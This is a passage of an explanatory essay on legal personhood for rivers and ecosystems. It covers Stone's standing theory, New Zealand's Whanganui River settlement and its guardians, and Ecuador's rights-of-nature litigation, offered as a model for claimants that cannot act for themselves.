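# Legal personhood for rivers and ecosystems as a model for claimants that cannot act

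## What it means for something that cannot act to hold legal rights

A legal person is anything that a legal system treats as able to hold rights or duties of its own. Humans, companies, universities and states are all legal persons. Since 2008, several countries have extended the idea to the natural world. Ecuador wrote rights of nature into its constitution that year, New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and an Indian court declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons too. A river cannot hire a lawyer or open a bank account, so under each of these arrangements humans must do these things for it.

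The same difficulty arises whenever people divide something valuable and one of the claimants cannot speak. Suppose a settlement sets aside a tenth of a fund for a river. Somebody has to collect that tenth, keep the other claimants from taking it, and decide how to spend it. A "non-agent claimant" is anything, like this river, that people may owe something to but that cannot itself claim, manage or defend what it is owed. Lawyers have dealt with such claimants, mostly infants, for centuries, and the river laws borrow heavily from what they worked out.

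### Benefiting from rights and exercising them

The word "right" has several meanings in law. The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, in a passage reprinted in *Hohfeld on Rights*, sorted them into pairs, in which one party's right always corresponds to another party's duty. If Ali has lent Maria money, Ali's right to repayment and Maria's duty to repay are the same relation, described from each party's side. Visa Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, contrasts this with the case of Jane, who likes to look at the neighbour's garden from her house. Jane may look, but the neighbour may put up a tall fence, because nobody has a duty to keep the view open.

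A legal power, unlike a right, is the ability to change people's rights and duties by a deliberate act, such as signing a contract, selling a house or forgiving a debt. Ali, who is owed money, has both a right to be paid and a power to waive that right.

An infant can hold legal rights without being able to exercise them. In Kurki's example, a baby called Mari can own property, be a party to a contract, and receive compensation from someone who injures her. She also has standing, the entitlement to bring a particular matter before a court, which a passer-by who only saw the injury would lack. But Mari cannot sign the contract, start the lawsuit or decide whether to settle it. Kurki calls her position passive legal personhood, and that of adults of sound mind, who can also exercise their rights, active legal personhood.

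A guardian is a person or body with authority to act in the name of a claimant that cannot act, and the claimant receives the benefit of what the guardian does. Guardians also take on duties. If an infant inherits a house that is taxed every year, then on Kurki's analysis the guardian has the duty to deal with the tax for as long as the guardianship lasts. A new guardian would take over that duty, and the infant would still own the house.

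Besides a guardian, a next friend or a trustee can act for a party that cannot act for itself. A next friend brings a single lawsuit for the party and has no authority over its other affairs. A trustee owns property but must manage it for someone else, the beneficiary. Common-law countries often hold a child's property this way. Civil-law countries generally lack trusts, but many reach much the same result for the child. Kurki notes that they let the child own the property outright but withhold the right to administer it.

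Companies cannot speak either, but they own property and sue in their own names, with directors and employees acting for them. Roman cities could already hold property as corporate bodies, and medieval monasteries needed to because monks could not own anything themselves. Pope Innocent IV declared such bodies to be fictional persons. A company has an advantage over an infant or a river because its shareholders have money at stake and therefore a reason to watch the directors.

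All of these representatives need a mandate, a standard for what to pursue. A child's guardian can have a short one, since most people know roughly what is good for a child. A river's guardian needs a more detailed one, and some philosophers doubt that a river has any interests to pursue.

Most lawyers use a thin definition of legal personhood like the one at the start of this section. Kurki thinks that definition is misleading and treats personhood as a bundle that includes protection of life and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, the status of something that nobody can own, standing in court, and several other items. A thing can hold some of these without the rest. This description fits nature rather well, because a legislature can give an ecosystem a defender in court without giving it any property.

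### Stone's three tests

The modern argument for giving rivers rights starts with *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), an article by Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California. In the introduction to the 2010 edition, Stone recalled raising the idea at the end of a property class to win back students who had begun to pack up. It caused an uproar, and Stone then had to work out what it could mean for a tree to have a right, and asked the library for a pending case in which the answer would matter.

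The library found a suitable case within half an hour. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, was trying to stop Walt Disney Enterprises from building a $35 million resort in Mineral King, a wilderness valley in California. An appeals court had dismissed the case on the ground that the club itself had suffered no injury, without considering whether the resort's permit was lawful. Stone wrote his article quickly because Supreme Court Justice William O. Douglas had agreed to write the preface to the journal issue and would see the manuscript. The Supreme Court ruled against the club in 1972. Douglas dissented, citing Stone, and said that the valley should have been the plaintiff.

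Stone's account of rights begins with a minimum. Nobody has a legal right unless some public authority is prepared to review actions that appear to infringe it. A student whom a university can expel without any official asking for reasons has no legal right to an education. To be a holder of legal rights, a thing must also pass three tests:

1. Legal actions can be brought at its behest.
2. A court deciding whether to grant relief must take injury to it into account.
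3. The relief must run to its benefit.

Stone illustrates the tests with two imaginary societies that permit slavery but discourage beating slaves. In the first, the master sues the attacker and collects the slave's lost market value. In the second, the slave sues, the court measures damages by the slave's pain and suffering, and the slave keeps the money. Slaves have some protection in both societies, but only the slave who can sue holds a right.

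The tests supply what Stone calls a skeleton. A legislature or a court still has to decide how strong the rights are, including which harms to forbid and how good a reason must be to excuse them. Stone calls it silly to suppose that environmental rights would mean nobody could cut down a tree. Rights can be limited, as they are for corporations, which cannot plead the Fifth Amendment.

### One stream, two lawsuits

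Suppose a factory pollutes a stream and only downstream landowners can sue. If a hundred landowners each lose $100 a year (the figures are mostly Stone's), the total harm is $10,000, but no single owner has much reason to pay for a lawsuit. Some may also be polluting the stream or depend on the factory for a living. In 1895 California's highest court refused the attorney general's request to stop a lumber mill's pollution because the downstream owners, most of whom made their living from the mill, had not complained.

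If an owner does sue, the court weighs the owner's economic loss against the cost to the factory of stopping. Pennsylvania's highest court did this in 1886 and let a coal company keep discharging mine water, because a "mere personal inconvenience" had to yield to a great public industry. Dead fish and turtles counted only if they cost a landowner money.

Winning the lawsuit may not help the stream either. Suppose the pollution does $10,000 of damage to the stream each year, the owners who sue lose $3,000 between them, and cleaning up would cost the factory $6,000 (the $6,000 is added here to Stone's figures). If the court awards damages, the factory saves money by paying the $3,000 and continuing to pollute. If the court orders it to stop, the owners can agree to let it continue for a price between $3,000 and $6,000, which leaves both sides better off. Either way, the stream still suffers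 $10,000 of damage a year that the factory could prevent for $6,000.

If the stream can sue through a guardian, the case no longer depends on a landowner being willing to bring it. The guardian has to show that the factory changed the stream, for instance from "oxygenated and teeming with fish" to lifeless, but doesn't have to show that anyone lost income. Damages are the cost of repairing the stream by dredging it, restocking it with fish and restoring its oxygen. The factory spends the $6,000 to avoid a $10,000 bill. If it pollutes anyway, the damages go into a fund for repairing the stream. The landowners cannot bargain away the court's order, because the stream is a party to it.

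Part of this gain has little to do with nature, because the guardian could also combine people's losses that are too small or too remote for anyone to sue over, such as those of people who sell fishing tackle or rent out rowboats. Stone concedes that an economist might see the stream's personhood as a mere trick for running a better class action. The disagreement with economists starts when the guardian seeks money for losses that have no market price, such as "the death of eagles and inedible crabs".

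Those losses are hard to value, and the cost of repair is not always a sensible measure. Stone imagines a coastal nuclear plant that would save a million homes $1 a year each but would warm the sea enough to kill off a rare sea urchin. Preventing the warming would use up the entire saving. Stone suggests that the plant might pay to establish a colony elsewhere. Failing that, a court can make a rough estimate of the loss, preferably on the high side, as courts already do for human pain. Stone acknowledges that this figure is a decision about what society will value rather than something accounting could determine.

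Rights-of-nature laws since then have kept the scheme's outline. According to Kramm's *A Tale of Two (and More) Models of Rights of Nature*, these laws have in common that people going to court need not show harm to their own interests, and that any relief goes to nature.

### The guardian Stone had in mind

Stone modeled guardianship for nature on the procedure for an adult who can no longer manage their own affairs. People concerned for that adult show a court what has happened and ask it to appoint someone. A "friend" of a forest or river that seemed to be in danger could likewise apply to become its guardian. Stone expected established bodies like the Environmental Defense Fund to apply. A guardian might have the right to inspect the land, and would monitor discharges and speak for the river when officials set water standards. The river's fund would pay the guardian's fees.

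Stone wanted nature to have official guardians, although it would have been simpler to let more people sue, as American courts were already starting to do. The new cases mostly rested on particular statutes about federal agencies, so they left out much private pollution. They also let the same people sue repeatedly over the same harm. If a Committee to Preserve our Trees lost its case, its members could regroup two years later as the Massapequa Sylvan Protection League and sue again. If an official guardian sued and lost, the judgment would bind the trees. A guardian would also stay on between lawsuits and come to know the ward's problems, which a next friend has no reason to do.

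Stone argued that government care of public land does not remove the need for guardians, because the US Department of the Interior has authority only over federal land and has many other interests to satisfy. Stone did not doubt that officials were running Social Security for the benefit of people like Stone, but still wanted to keep the right to challenge them. This is a good argument against relying on officials alone, but guardians can also betray or neglect a river. Stone acknowledged in a footnote that no human beneficiary has a selfish reason to keep watch over them. The proposed remedies were removal by the court and supervision by the attorney general, as with charitable trusts.

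Douglas wrote that appointing a representative for an inanimate object would differ little from the appointments judges already make for children in litigation or for the estates of the dead. Takacs (2023), in *Standing for Rivers, Mountains—and Trees—in the Anthropocene*, thinks Stone's imagination failed in the choice of guardian. Stone looked to conservation groups and scientists, and did not consider the Indigenous peoples who had long looked after particular rivers and whom several later laws put in charge.

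### Whose name is on the account, and what is in it

Legislators can give a river a representative in two ways. Under direct personhood, they make the river a legal person. Kurki (2022), in *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, gives the Whanganui River as an example. Under indirect personhood, they create a separate legal person and charge it with looking after the river. In the Australian state of Victoria, for example, the Victorian Environmental Water Holder manages water set aside for the environment.

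Kurki argues that the direct form is really the indirect one under another name, since a river cannot be wronged and a body of people does all the acting anyway. The name may still matter. Kurki compares a country that offers marriage to some couples and civil partnership to others, with identical legal effects, and many people would reasonably object to that. Officials may also take a river more seriously when a statute calls it a person. For the river's finances, though, the choice of form probably matters less than what the representative may own and what the mandate requires.

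Protective rights differ from assets, which discussions of rights can easily overlook. A protective right requires others to refrain from some harm. Ecuador's constitution, for example, gives nature the right to respect for its existence and to the maintenance of its cycles. An asset is something the claimant, or a body acting for it, owns and can use, such as the water entitlements in Victoria. Stone's stream starts with only protective rights and receives money when someone violates them and has to pay. A guardian can leave a protective right unused for years, at little cost, until someone threatens the river, but must manage an asset all the time, deciding what to spend, what to save and whom to trust with the accounts.

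The difference becomes important when people divide wealth on a very large scale. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy beyond Earth that a civilisation starting here could eventually reach and use. If people divided it among claimants, each claimant's share would be a defined fraction held for its benefit.

Some of the possible claimants, including animals, could not collect a share themselves, just as the Whanganui River could not. The river cases offer a model because legislatures and courts have had to decide who speaks for a thing that cannot speak and what that person may do. Stone expected the reasoning to extend further, and remarked in a footnote that it might apply to animals and even to "humanoids, computers, and so forth". The 2010 edition also includes a chapter on a Global Commons Trust Fund, with sections on the oceans, the atmosphere and space. But a share of the cosmic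 endowment would be an asset, and much of what the law has so far given to nature is protection.

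## How a statute made the Whanganui River a person with named guardians

The Whanganui River owns parts of its bed and a NZ$30 million fund, but not its water. A two-person office called Te Pou Tupua manages the river's parts of the bed and the fund in its name. New Zealand's parliament set up this arrangement in 2017 to settle a dispute between Māori and the state that had lasted more than a century, and many of the details make sense only as terms of that settlement.

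### The claim and the settlement

The Whanganui River runs 290 km from the slopes of Mount Tongariro to the Tasman Sea. Whanganui Iwi (an iwi is a tribe) descend from three ancestors whose people fished, travelled and lived along it. According to Te Arawhiti's *Whanganui Iwi (River Settlement)*, a summary by the government office that handled such settlements, fourteen chiefs from the river signed the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. The Crown later altered the rapids so that steamers could use the river, and by 1891 most of the eel weirs were gone. In 1903 Parliament declared, without consulting Whanganui Iwi, that the beds of all navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown.

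Whanganui Iwi began fighting for the riverbed in the courts in 1938. Several courts found that the iwi had held it under their own customs in 1840, and a Royal Commission found in 1950 that they would still be its customary owners if not for the 1903 law. They lost in 1962, when the Court of Appeal held that the Crown had ended their ownership by granting titles to the land along the banks. By then the Crown had also authorised diverting water from the river into the Tongariro Power Scheme, again without consulting them, and the diversions began in 1971.

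In 1990 their representatives took the river claim to the Waitangi Tribunal, which inquires into breaches of the Treaty, and on 5 August 2014 they signed a deed of settlement with the Crown. Te Arawhiti lists what the Crown agreed to pay:

- $81 million, plus interest, to Whanganui Iwi as redress
- $30 million for the river's fund
- $200,000 a year for 20 years to support Te Pou Tupua and its advisers
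- $430,000 towards setting up a strategy group and writing a strategy for the river

That comes to about $115 million before interest, roughly 30 per cent of it for the river and its institutions. In exchange, Whanganui Iwi gave up all their historical claims to the river. New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* (2017) put the deed into law and barred the courts and the tribunal from reopening those claims.

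### The living whole

In the court battles, Whanganui Iwi had to claim the riverbed alone, because English law had no way to claim a river as one thing. The Crown acknowledges this in the Act. Section 12 instead recognises Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole", comprising the river from the mountains to the sea with all its physical and metaphysical elements. The river here includes its tributaries, connected lakes and wetlands, and all their beds.

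Section 13 sets out four values, known together as Tupua te Kawa. In short:

- The river is a source of spiritual and physical sustenance.
- It flows from the mountains to the sea as one whole.
- The iwi and hapū (kin groups within an iwi) of the river have an inalienable connection with it and a responsibility to it.
- Its many streams and communities form one river and work together for its health.

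None of the four sets a measurable standard, such as a minimum summer flow. Three explicitly include the people who live by the river, so the four together do not call for keeping it as wilderness.

Under section 14, Te Awa Tupua is a legal person with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities" of one, and Te Pou Tupua must exercise them on its behalf. The river is much like an infant who owns a house but cannot sign anything. The Act also specifies how some existing laws apply to the river. For example, the river can apply to register as a charity, and it counts as a public authority under the Resource Management Act 1991 (RMA), which was the country's main planning and environmental law until 2026.

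### What officials must do about the river's status

Legal personality alone would do little to change decisions about the river, since councils and ministers make most of them under other statutes. Parliament therefore told those officials how much weight to give the river. The weakest duty requires anyone using a statutory power that affects the river to treat the whole framework as a relevant consideration.

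Two stronger duties apply under the statutes listed in Schedule 2. When a council writes or changes a regional or district plan under the RMA, it must "recognise and provide for" the river's status and the four values, so the plan has to include some provision for them. When it decides on a resource consent, which is a permit for one activity, it only has to "have particular regard to" them. This means it must consider them seriously but may conclude that something else matters more.

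Officials also keep their existing discretion and must act consistently with the purpose of the statute they are applying. They may treat the river's status as the deciding factor, but need not. They must state in any written decision how they met the duty. This requirement is useful because a decision is easier to challenge if the council failed to address the duty than if it considered the river and went ahead anyway.

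Under section 16, unless the Act expressly provides otherwise, it does not limit existing private property rights in the river or affect anyone's rights to water, wildlife, fish or plants. The river, which section 12 describes as an "indivisible and living whole", therefore does not own its water or fish.

### Two people in one office

The iwi with interests in the river (the Act lists eight) nominate one of the two members of Te Pou Tupua, and the environment minister nominates the other on behalf of the Crown. Each side must tell the other whom it is considering and invite comments. The two sides then jointly appoint both members for three years. Both sides must also agree to remove a member, so the minister cannot dismiss even the Crown's nominee without the iwi.

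Both members owe their duty to the river, so the Crown's nominee does not speak for the Crown. They must act in the river's interests and consistently with the four values, and must promote its "health and well-being", which the Act defines to include social, cultural and economic health as well as environmental health. This mandate is broad enough that two conscientious members could easily disagree about a project that would bring work to the river towns but take water out of the river. The Act contains no rule for breaking a tie.

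The members are not personally liable for what they do in good faith within their powers. They must publish an annual report with financial statements, which a minister must present to Parliament, and the Auditor-General audits the office. The office's income is exempt from tax, but any amount it spends outside the river framework counts as taxable income.

A three-person group called Te Karewao advises Te Pou Tupua. The trustees of Ngā Tāngata Tiaki o Whanganui, the trust that represents Whanganui Iwi, appoint one member of the group, the other iwi appoint another, and the local councils appoint the third. Te Pou Tupua can hand tasks to the group but not decisions. The trust also provides administrative support to Te Pou Tupua, unless the two agree otherwise.

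### The riverbed, the fund and the liabilities

Under the Act, the Crown transferred its parts of the riverbed to Te Awa Tupua, along with the Crown's gravel, sand and shingle in them. The transfer excluded roads, railways, structures and any stretch that somebody else owned. Other owners may add their parts later if Te Pou Tupua agrees. If the river changes course onto certain kinds of Crown land, the new bed also becomes the property of Te Awa Tupua.

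Te Pou Tupua cannot sell or mortgage the parts of the riverbed that came from the Crown, though it can sell their gravel, sand and shingle and may grant leases and similar interests for less than 35 years. Where the bed was part of a national park, reserve or conservation area before the transfer, it keeps that status, and the same officials still manage it under conservation law, although Te Pou Tupua holds the title for the river.

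The $30 million fund is called Te Korotete. Te Awa Tupua holds it, and Te Pou Tupua makes the final decisions after taking advice from Te Karewao. The Crown's $30 million must go out in competitive grants, which are open to anyone with a project for the river's health, but Te Pou Tupua may spend the fund's income and money from other donors on its own work, including its costs. At an illustrative return of 4 per cent a year, the fund would earn $1.2 million, six times the Crown's annual payment for running the office of Te Pou Tupua. The annual payments stop after 20 years but the office is permanent, so the fund's income may eventually have to pay for the guardians.

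Because owning land can be expensive, especially if it is polluted, the Act excludes the river's liability for cleaning up contamination from when the Crown held the bed, for existing structures and activities, and for public access. The Crown keeps any liabilities it already had. The river pays no local property tax on its bed. If Te Pou Tupua incurs another liability over this land and cannot pay, it must notify the iwi's trustees and two ministers, who must consider proposals for meeting the cost but need not provide any money.

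### A company asks to take water

Suppose a company wants to irrigate farmland by pumping water out of the river through a new pipe fixed to the riverbed. Under the RMA, it applies to the regional council for a resource consent. Notifying an application means inviting submissions from the public or from the people affected. If the council is going to notify this one, or seems likely to, it must tell Te Pou Tupua about it. If the council expects to decide without notifying anyone, the Act does not require it to tell the river's guardians.

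The company does not need Te Pou Tupua's permission to use the water, because section 46 expressly rules out such a requirement. The section adds only that the council may decide that Te Pou Tupua is an "affected person". When the council invites submissions only from affected people, Te Pou Tupua can make one only if the council has decided that it is affected.

Oddly, the iwi's trustees have a slightly clearer right to be heard about the river than Te Pou Tupua, the river's own representative. The trustees have an explicit right to make a submission and be heard on any matter affecting the river, provided that a process for submissions or a hearing exists. Te Pou Tupua may take part only where other legislation already entitles it to.

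If Te Pou Tupua does get a say and opposes the application, it might argue that the pump would leave too little water for eels in a dry summer. It can pay for its own expert out of the fund's income, or ask a government department for technical advice, which the department must give where practicable and appropriate. If there is a hearing, the council chooses the panel, but it must consult Te Pou Tupua about who should sit on it. The council must also have particular regard to Te Pou Tupua's register of commissioners, who between them know the river and Māori customary law.

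Te Pou Tupua might instead reach an agreement with the company and approve the application in writing. Under the RMA, a council normally disregards any harm to a person who has given written approval. The Act makes an exception here, so the council must still consider every effect on the river, even if the guardian made a bad or corrupt deal.

The council then decides whether to grant the consent. It must have particular regard to the river's status, the four values and the strategy for the river, and must explain in its decision how it did so. It may refuse the consent because of the river or grant it over Te Pou Tupua's objection. If it grants the consent, a party that made a submission can generally appeal to the Environment Court, where judges decide and Te Pou Tupua is again one party among several.

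The guardians have more control over where the company puts its pipe than over the water that runs through it. The company may need Te Pou Tupua's consent to attach the pipe to the riverbed, as it would need any landowner's consent to use their property. If the stretch belongs to Te Awa Tupua and lies outside the parks and reserves, Te Pou Tupua can probably refuse or set terms, though the company might avoid this by moving the pipe to a privately owned stretch.

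Te Pou Tupua has a better chance of limiting such pumping when the council writes its regional plan, including rules for how much water people may take in total. The stronger duty, to "recognise and provide for" the river's status, applies at that stage. Neither duty applies to old consents. The Act preserved those and the existing rights of state-owned and partly state-owned companies, so the diversions for the Tongariro Power Scheme continued. The Crown acknowledges in the Act that the diversions remain "a significant grievance".

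### The strategy for the river

Te Kōpuka, a separate body of up to 17 members, writes the strategy, Te Heke Ngahuru. Under the Act, the trustees appoint one member. Whanganui Iwi and the other river iwi jointly appoint up to five, and councils appoint up to four. The rest come from the conservation department, the fish and game council, the power company Genesis Energy, and environmental, tourism, recreational and farming interests.

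Te Kōpuka decides by consensus where it can and otherwise by a 75 per cent majority. With all 17 members present and voting, a decision needs 13 votes, so any five members can block it. The six iwi appointees could therefore block a strategy on their own, and the four council appointees could do so if Genesis joined them.

The strategy identifies problems and recommends actions but does not bind anyone. Officials must have particular regard to it, and councils must consider their plans in light of it. Te Kōpuka had 18 months after the settlement took effect to publish a draft, and it must begin a review within ten years of announcing the approved version.

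### The office since 2017

The first members of Te Pou Tupua were Dame Tariana Turia, a former government minister, and Turama Hawira (Wilson, 2017, *Whanganui River representatives appointed*). Turia stepped down in 2021. The Crown and the iwi's trust then appointed Keria Ponga alongside Hawira for three years (Scoop, *Appointment Of New Te Pou Tupua Welcomed*). That term ended in October 2024. By then Parliament had added a rule that members stay in office until they are reappointed or replaced, so that the river keeps its representatives when the nominators are slow to act. Under that rule, Ponga and Hawira remain in office unless they have resigned or the nominators have removed or replaced them.

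In Waatea News' *Kaitiaki give voice to Whanganui awa* (2021), Sheena Maru, then chair of the iwi's trust, described the job as making sure that people who make decisions about the river know its values and consider the voices of its people. Maru, who was closely involved, also thought that having representatives was changing how people saw the river. That claim concerns attitudes rather than the state of the water.

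It also describes a different job from the one Stone mainly had in mind for a guardian, which was suing polluters. Te Pou Tupua can sue, because the river has all the powers of a legal person. But the Act specifically mentions the office applying to a court for only a few purposes, such as moving land into the river's ownership and stopping businesses from using the name Te Awa Tupua without permission. The office's main way to influence decisions about water is to persuade a council, and it can challenge the result in court.

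### The end of the Resource Management Act

In September 2026 Parliament replaced the RMA with two new laws, the Planning Act and the Natural Environment Act. Councils are still processing consents under the RMA. The New Zealand Government's *New planning laws receive Royal assent* (2026) sets out a timetable in which ministers finish the first national policies in 2027, councils publish draft regional spatial plans in 2028, and the new system becomes fully operational through 2029 and 2030.

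The river remains a legal person and keeps its bed and its fund, but it is uncertain how much its status will weigh in decisions. The duty to treat the framework as a relevant consideration applies to all statutory powers, including those under the new laws. The two stronger duties depend on the lists in Schedule 2 of the Act, which in July 2026 still referred to the RMA. The river's position under the new system therefore depends on how those references carry over, particularly whether the duty to "recognise and provide for" still applies when a council writes its plan.

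The new system also changes when the important decisions happen. According to the New Zealand Government (2025), each layer of plans and permits must implement the layer above it. Xinhua's *New Zealand passes legislation for new resource management system* (2026) reports an official estimate that about 45 per cent of the applications now required, or 15,000 to 22,000 a year, could disappear. If some of those concern the river, Te Pou Tupua will have fewer chances to object to individual projects and more reason to get involved early, when ministers and councils write the rules. That might help the river, since its status has had the most effect in planning, but only if the stronger duty survives and the national policies leave councils room to act on it.

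Iwi are also losing their Mana Whakahono ā Rohe, agreements with councils about how they take part in planning. Eight existed when the government introduced the new laws in late 2025, and iwi and councils then agreed or started several dozen more. Ministers objected to the rapid increase and decided that none would carry over (New Zealand Government, *Better planning for growth and environment*, 2026). Councils may instead sign narrower agreements, which can cover the steps needed to carry out Treaty settlements. The river settlement could qualify, but the councils will not have to sign.

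New Zealand's Parliament is considering a second Whanganui settlement, which deals with land. The *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill* follows a deed signed in May 2026 and, with certain exceptions, does not change the river's Act.

### Te Urewera and Taranaki Maunga

Parliament had tried legal personhood once before, with Te Urewera, a forested mountain region that used to be a national park. The 2014 Act opens in language seldom found in statutes, describing Te Urewera as "a fortress of nature, alive with history" in a passage reprinted in The Spinoff's *If the hills could sue*. Reynecke's *The Braided River of Legal Personality* explains that the Act moved governance of the park from central government to the Te Urewera Board, although under heavy constraints. The board therefore governs the land it represents, whereas Te Pou Tupua speaks for a river whose water other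 people regulate.

In 2025 Parliament also made Taranaki Maunga, a volcano on the west coast of the North Island, part of a legal person. Its representative body is larger than the river's, with four members from the iwi and four appointed by the conservation minister. The eight iwi of Taranaki also have their own collective, Te Tōpuni Ngārahu. Tukaki (2026), in *Eight Iwi, One Kaupapa*, reported that the collective now hopes to strengthen Māori leadership across the region, as well as care for the mountain. The settlement may come to matter as much for the organisation it created among the iwi as for the mountain's legal status.

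### Whether Māori gained authority over the river

Some of the sharpest criticism of these laws is that they gave Māori too little. Reynecke sees personhood as a compromise that shows that the Crown was unwilling to bring tikanga, Māori customary law, fully into the legal system, or to hand over power, property and sovereignty. Ownership of the riverbed supports the point about property. Several courts had found that Whanganui Iwi held the bed in 1840, but when the Crown finally gave up its parts of the bed, they went to Te Awa Tupua. According to Te Arawhiti's summary, Whanganui Iwi would not own them.

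*The limits of legal personhood* (Simon, 2026) argues that the Act borrows Māori concepts but leaves the state to decide what they mean in practice, so Māori take part in decisions while the Crown keeps the final say. Simon calls this "managed inclusion" and contrasts it with mana motuhake, or Māori sovereignty. Simon sees Te Pou Tupua as part of the problem because the river becomes a legal subject only through human proxies whom the state has approved.

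The complaint about proxies is a weak objection to this Act, since any river would need humans to act for it in court, whoever appointed them. The complaint about the state's role is much stronger, because the Crown nominates one of the two guardians, and councils and courts working under Parliament's statutes decide who may take the water.

Gerrard Albert, who had what a government minister called a "pivotal role" in the settlement (Scoop, *New Member Appointed To Waitangi Tribunal*), sees it differently. He told the NZ Herald that Te Awa Tupua establishes that "you can't move without the hapū and iwi". Jacinta Ruru, a law professor at the University of Otago, told The Spinoff that she also welcomes legal personhood, but as only the start of a Māori contribution to the legal system.

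Much in the Act supports Albert. Iwi choose one of the guardians and can protect that person from dismissal. They can block a strategy for the river, and their trustees have a right to be heard at any hearing about it. The trustees also have a narrow power that is close to a veto. Each year they can notify the authorities of customary activities planned for particular places and dates, such as canoe journeys or fishing with traditional eel weirs. The authorities must then refuse any consent that would prevent or seriously harm those activities, unless the trustees agree to it.

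But the text favours Simon on the water itself. A council must weigh the river's status before it lets somebody take water, but it can sometimes decide without hearing from the iwi or Te Pou Tupua. Even when it hears from them, it can grant the consent over the objections of both.

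## How Ecuador gave nature rights that anyone can enforce

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature as a whole and lets anyone go to court to enforce them. It has no equivalent of Te Pou Tupua. Mayors, Indigenous communities, landowners and the government have brought cases on behalf of rivers, forests, mangroves and, in one case, a pet monkey called Estrellita.

President Rafael Correa convened an assembly in 2007 to write the constitution. According to *Pacha Mama vs. the State*, Cepeda-Hanley's review for the advocacy group Earth Law Center, Indigenous representatives and international environmental advocates shaped much of the wording, and nearly two-thirds of voters approved the constitution. The text refers to nature as Pachamama, or Mother Earth, and commits the country to sumak kawsay, a Kichwa idea of living well in harmony with nature. Correa then paid for social programmes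 by expanding oil drilling and mining, so the state earned money from activities that threatened the rights it had to protect.

### What nature is entitled to

Five articles set out the scheme:

- Article 10 makes nature a holder of whatever rights the constitution recognises for it.
- Article 71 gives nature the right to "full respect for its existence" and to the maintenance and regeneration of its life cycles, structure, functions and evolutionary processes. Any person, community, people or nationality may demand that public authorities uphold these rights.
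- Article 72 gives nature a right to restoration, separate from any compensation for people who depend on the damaged ecosystem.
- Article 73 requires the state to restrict activities that could drive species extinct, destroy ecosystems or permanently alter natural cycles.
- Article 74 gives people the right to benefit from natural resources that allow them to live well.

Nature's rights in Ecuador are all protective. Other articles of the constitution make water public property and biodiversity the property of the state, so a forest owns neither its streams nor its species. Article 74 also lets people continue to use nature. The Constitutional Court of Ecuador, in *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021), used an idea from ecology to limit that use. A forest can withstand some damage, but past certain limits it loses its structure and can no longer renew itself.

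A plaintiff does not have to show personal injury. The constitution did not create the official guardian that Stone had wanted, so a person who sues for a forest in Ecuador is closer to a next friend than a guardian.

### How a case runs

A plaintiff usually files an *acción de protección*, an urgent constitutional lawsuit, in a local court. The losing side can appeal to a provincial court. The Constitutional Court may then select the case to set a precedent for the whole country. Groups can also ask the Constitutional Court directly to strike down a law.

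Suppose a village wants to stop a mine upstream. It has to give the judge reason to think that the mine could do serious and irreversible damage, but need not prove that any damage has happened. If the ministry that approved the mine does not disprove the village's claims or provide information, the judge must presume under Article 86 that the claims are true. If scientists do not know what the mine would do, Article 396 still requires the state to take protective measures. Those who want to dig the mine must prove that it is safe.

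The company may reply that it has every permit the law requires. Kauffman and Martin (2023) explain in *How Ecuador's Courts Are Giving Form and Force to Rights of Nature* that this argument usually worked until 2019. It worked in 2013 for Cóndor Mirador, the country's first and largest open-pit mine. Then two provincial courts rejected it. One of the cases concerned the Piatúa River, where a hydroelectric concession had cut the flow by more than 90 percent. Although the government had done the environmental assessment and issued the licence properly, the judges ruled that it had violated the river's rights.

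Judges have a wide choice of remedies. After a road damaged the protected Collay Forest, a judge ordered the provincial government and the builder to replant it with native species, and also ordered a criminal investigation. Another court cancelled 52 gold-mining concessions that threatened the Aguarico River and the Cofán people who live along it.

The first successful case showed that a court order may achieve little. In 2011 international plaintiffs sued on behalf of the Vilcabamba River because a provincial road project was dumping excavated rock and soil into it without permits or an impact assessment. The provincial court in Loja ruled for the river because officials could not show that the project would cause no lasting change to it. The judges ordered the local government to stop the dumping and draw up a plan to repair the damage. According to Cepeda-Hanley, the government largely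 ignored the ruling.

### Why some lawsuits won and others failed

In the early years, the outcome of a lawsuit depended heavily on who was suing. Kauffman and Martin (2017), in *Can Rights of Nature Make Development More Sustainable?*, used documents and interviews from 2014 and 2015 to trace how 13 lawsuits were decided. Pressure from civil society was the least successful route, and activists lost the high-profile cases. They did better by bringing local cases with less political weight and by training lower-court judges.

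The state, by contrast, won every case in which it used nature's rights for its own purposes, partly because the courts had little independence from the president, according to Kauffman and Martin. In 2015, the environment ministry won a ruling that a shrimp farmer had to leave a mangrove reserve, despite the farmer's property rights. Tanasescu notes that the state also pursued illegal miners in nature's name while carrying out very destructive extraction itself. The state's wins contradict Cepeda-Hanley's claim that Vilcabamba was the only win for nature under Correa. A single success rate that combined state and citizen cases from this period would therefore be a poor measure of whether citizens could enforce the rights against their government.

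Probably without intending to, the state created precedents and taught judges about the new rights through its lawsuits, and some judges began applying those rights in cases where neither side had raised them.

By early 2022 Kauffman and Martin had counted 55 lawsuits, half of them from 2019 onwards, and nature was winning a larger share than before. They attribute much of the change to new judges. Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, held a referendum in 2018 that led to a temporary oversight council, which dismissed all nine members of the Constitutional Court for lack of independence. Their replacements took office in 2019 and began selecting rights-of-nature cases to set precedents. The timing fits this explanation well, but the new court also chose which cases to hear, and plaintiffs by then had a decade of rulings to cite, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the new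 judges alone.

### The permits in Los Cedros

The new court's most important case concerned Los Cedros, a 6,400-hectare cloud forest in north-western Ecuador that no road reaches. The government made it a protected forest in 1994. That status is weaker than a national park's, and the constitution's ban on mining in parks does not expressly cover protected forests.

In March 2017 the mining ministry granted the state mining company ENAMI two concessions of nearly 5,000 hectares each, overlapping the forest. In December the environment ministry permitted the first phase of exploration through an "environmental registration," which is for activities that officials classify as low-impact. A computer system generated the permit automatically after someone entered the data. ENAMI and its Canadian partner, Cornerstone, then began exploring.

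The mayor of Cotacachi, the local municipality, sued in November 2018. A judge rejected the case eight days later as a purely administrative matter. In 2019 the provincial court annulled the permit because nobody had properly consulted the surrounding communities, but it did not examine the rights of nature. The Constitutional Court took up the case in 2020 and held a hearing with scientists, residents, activists and mining companies.

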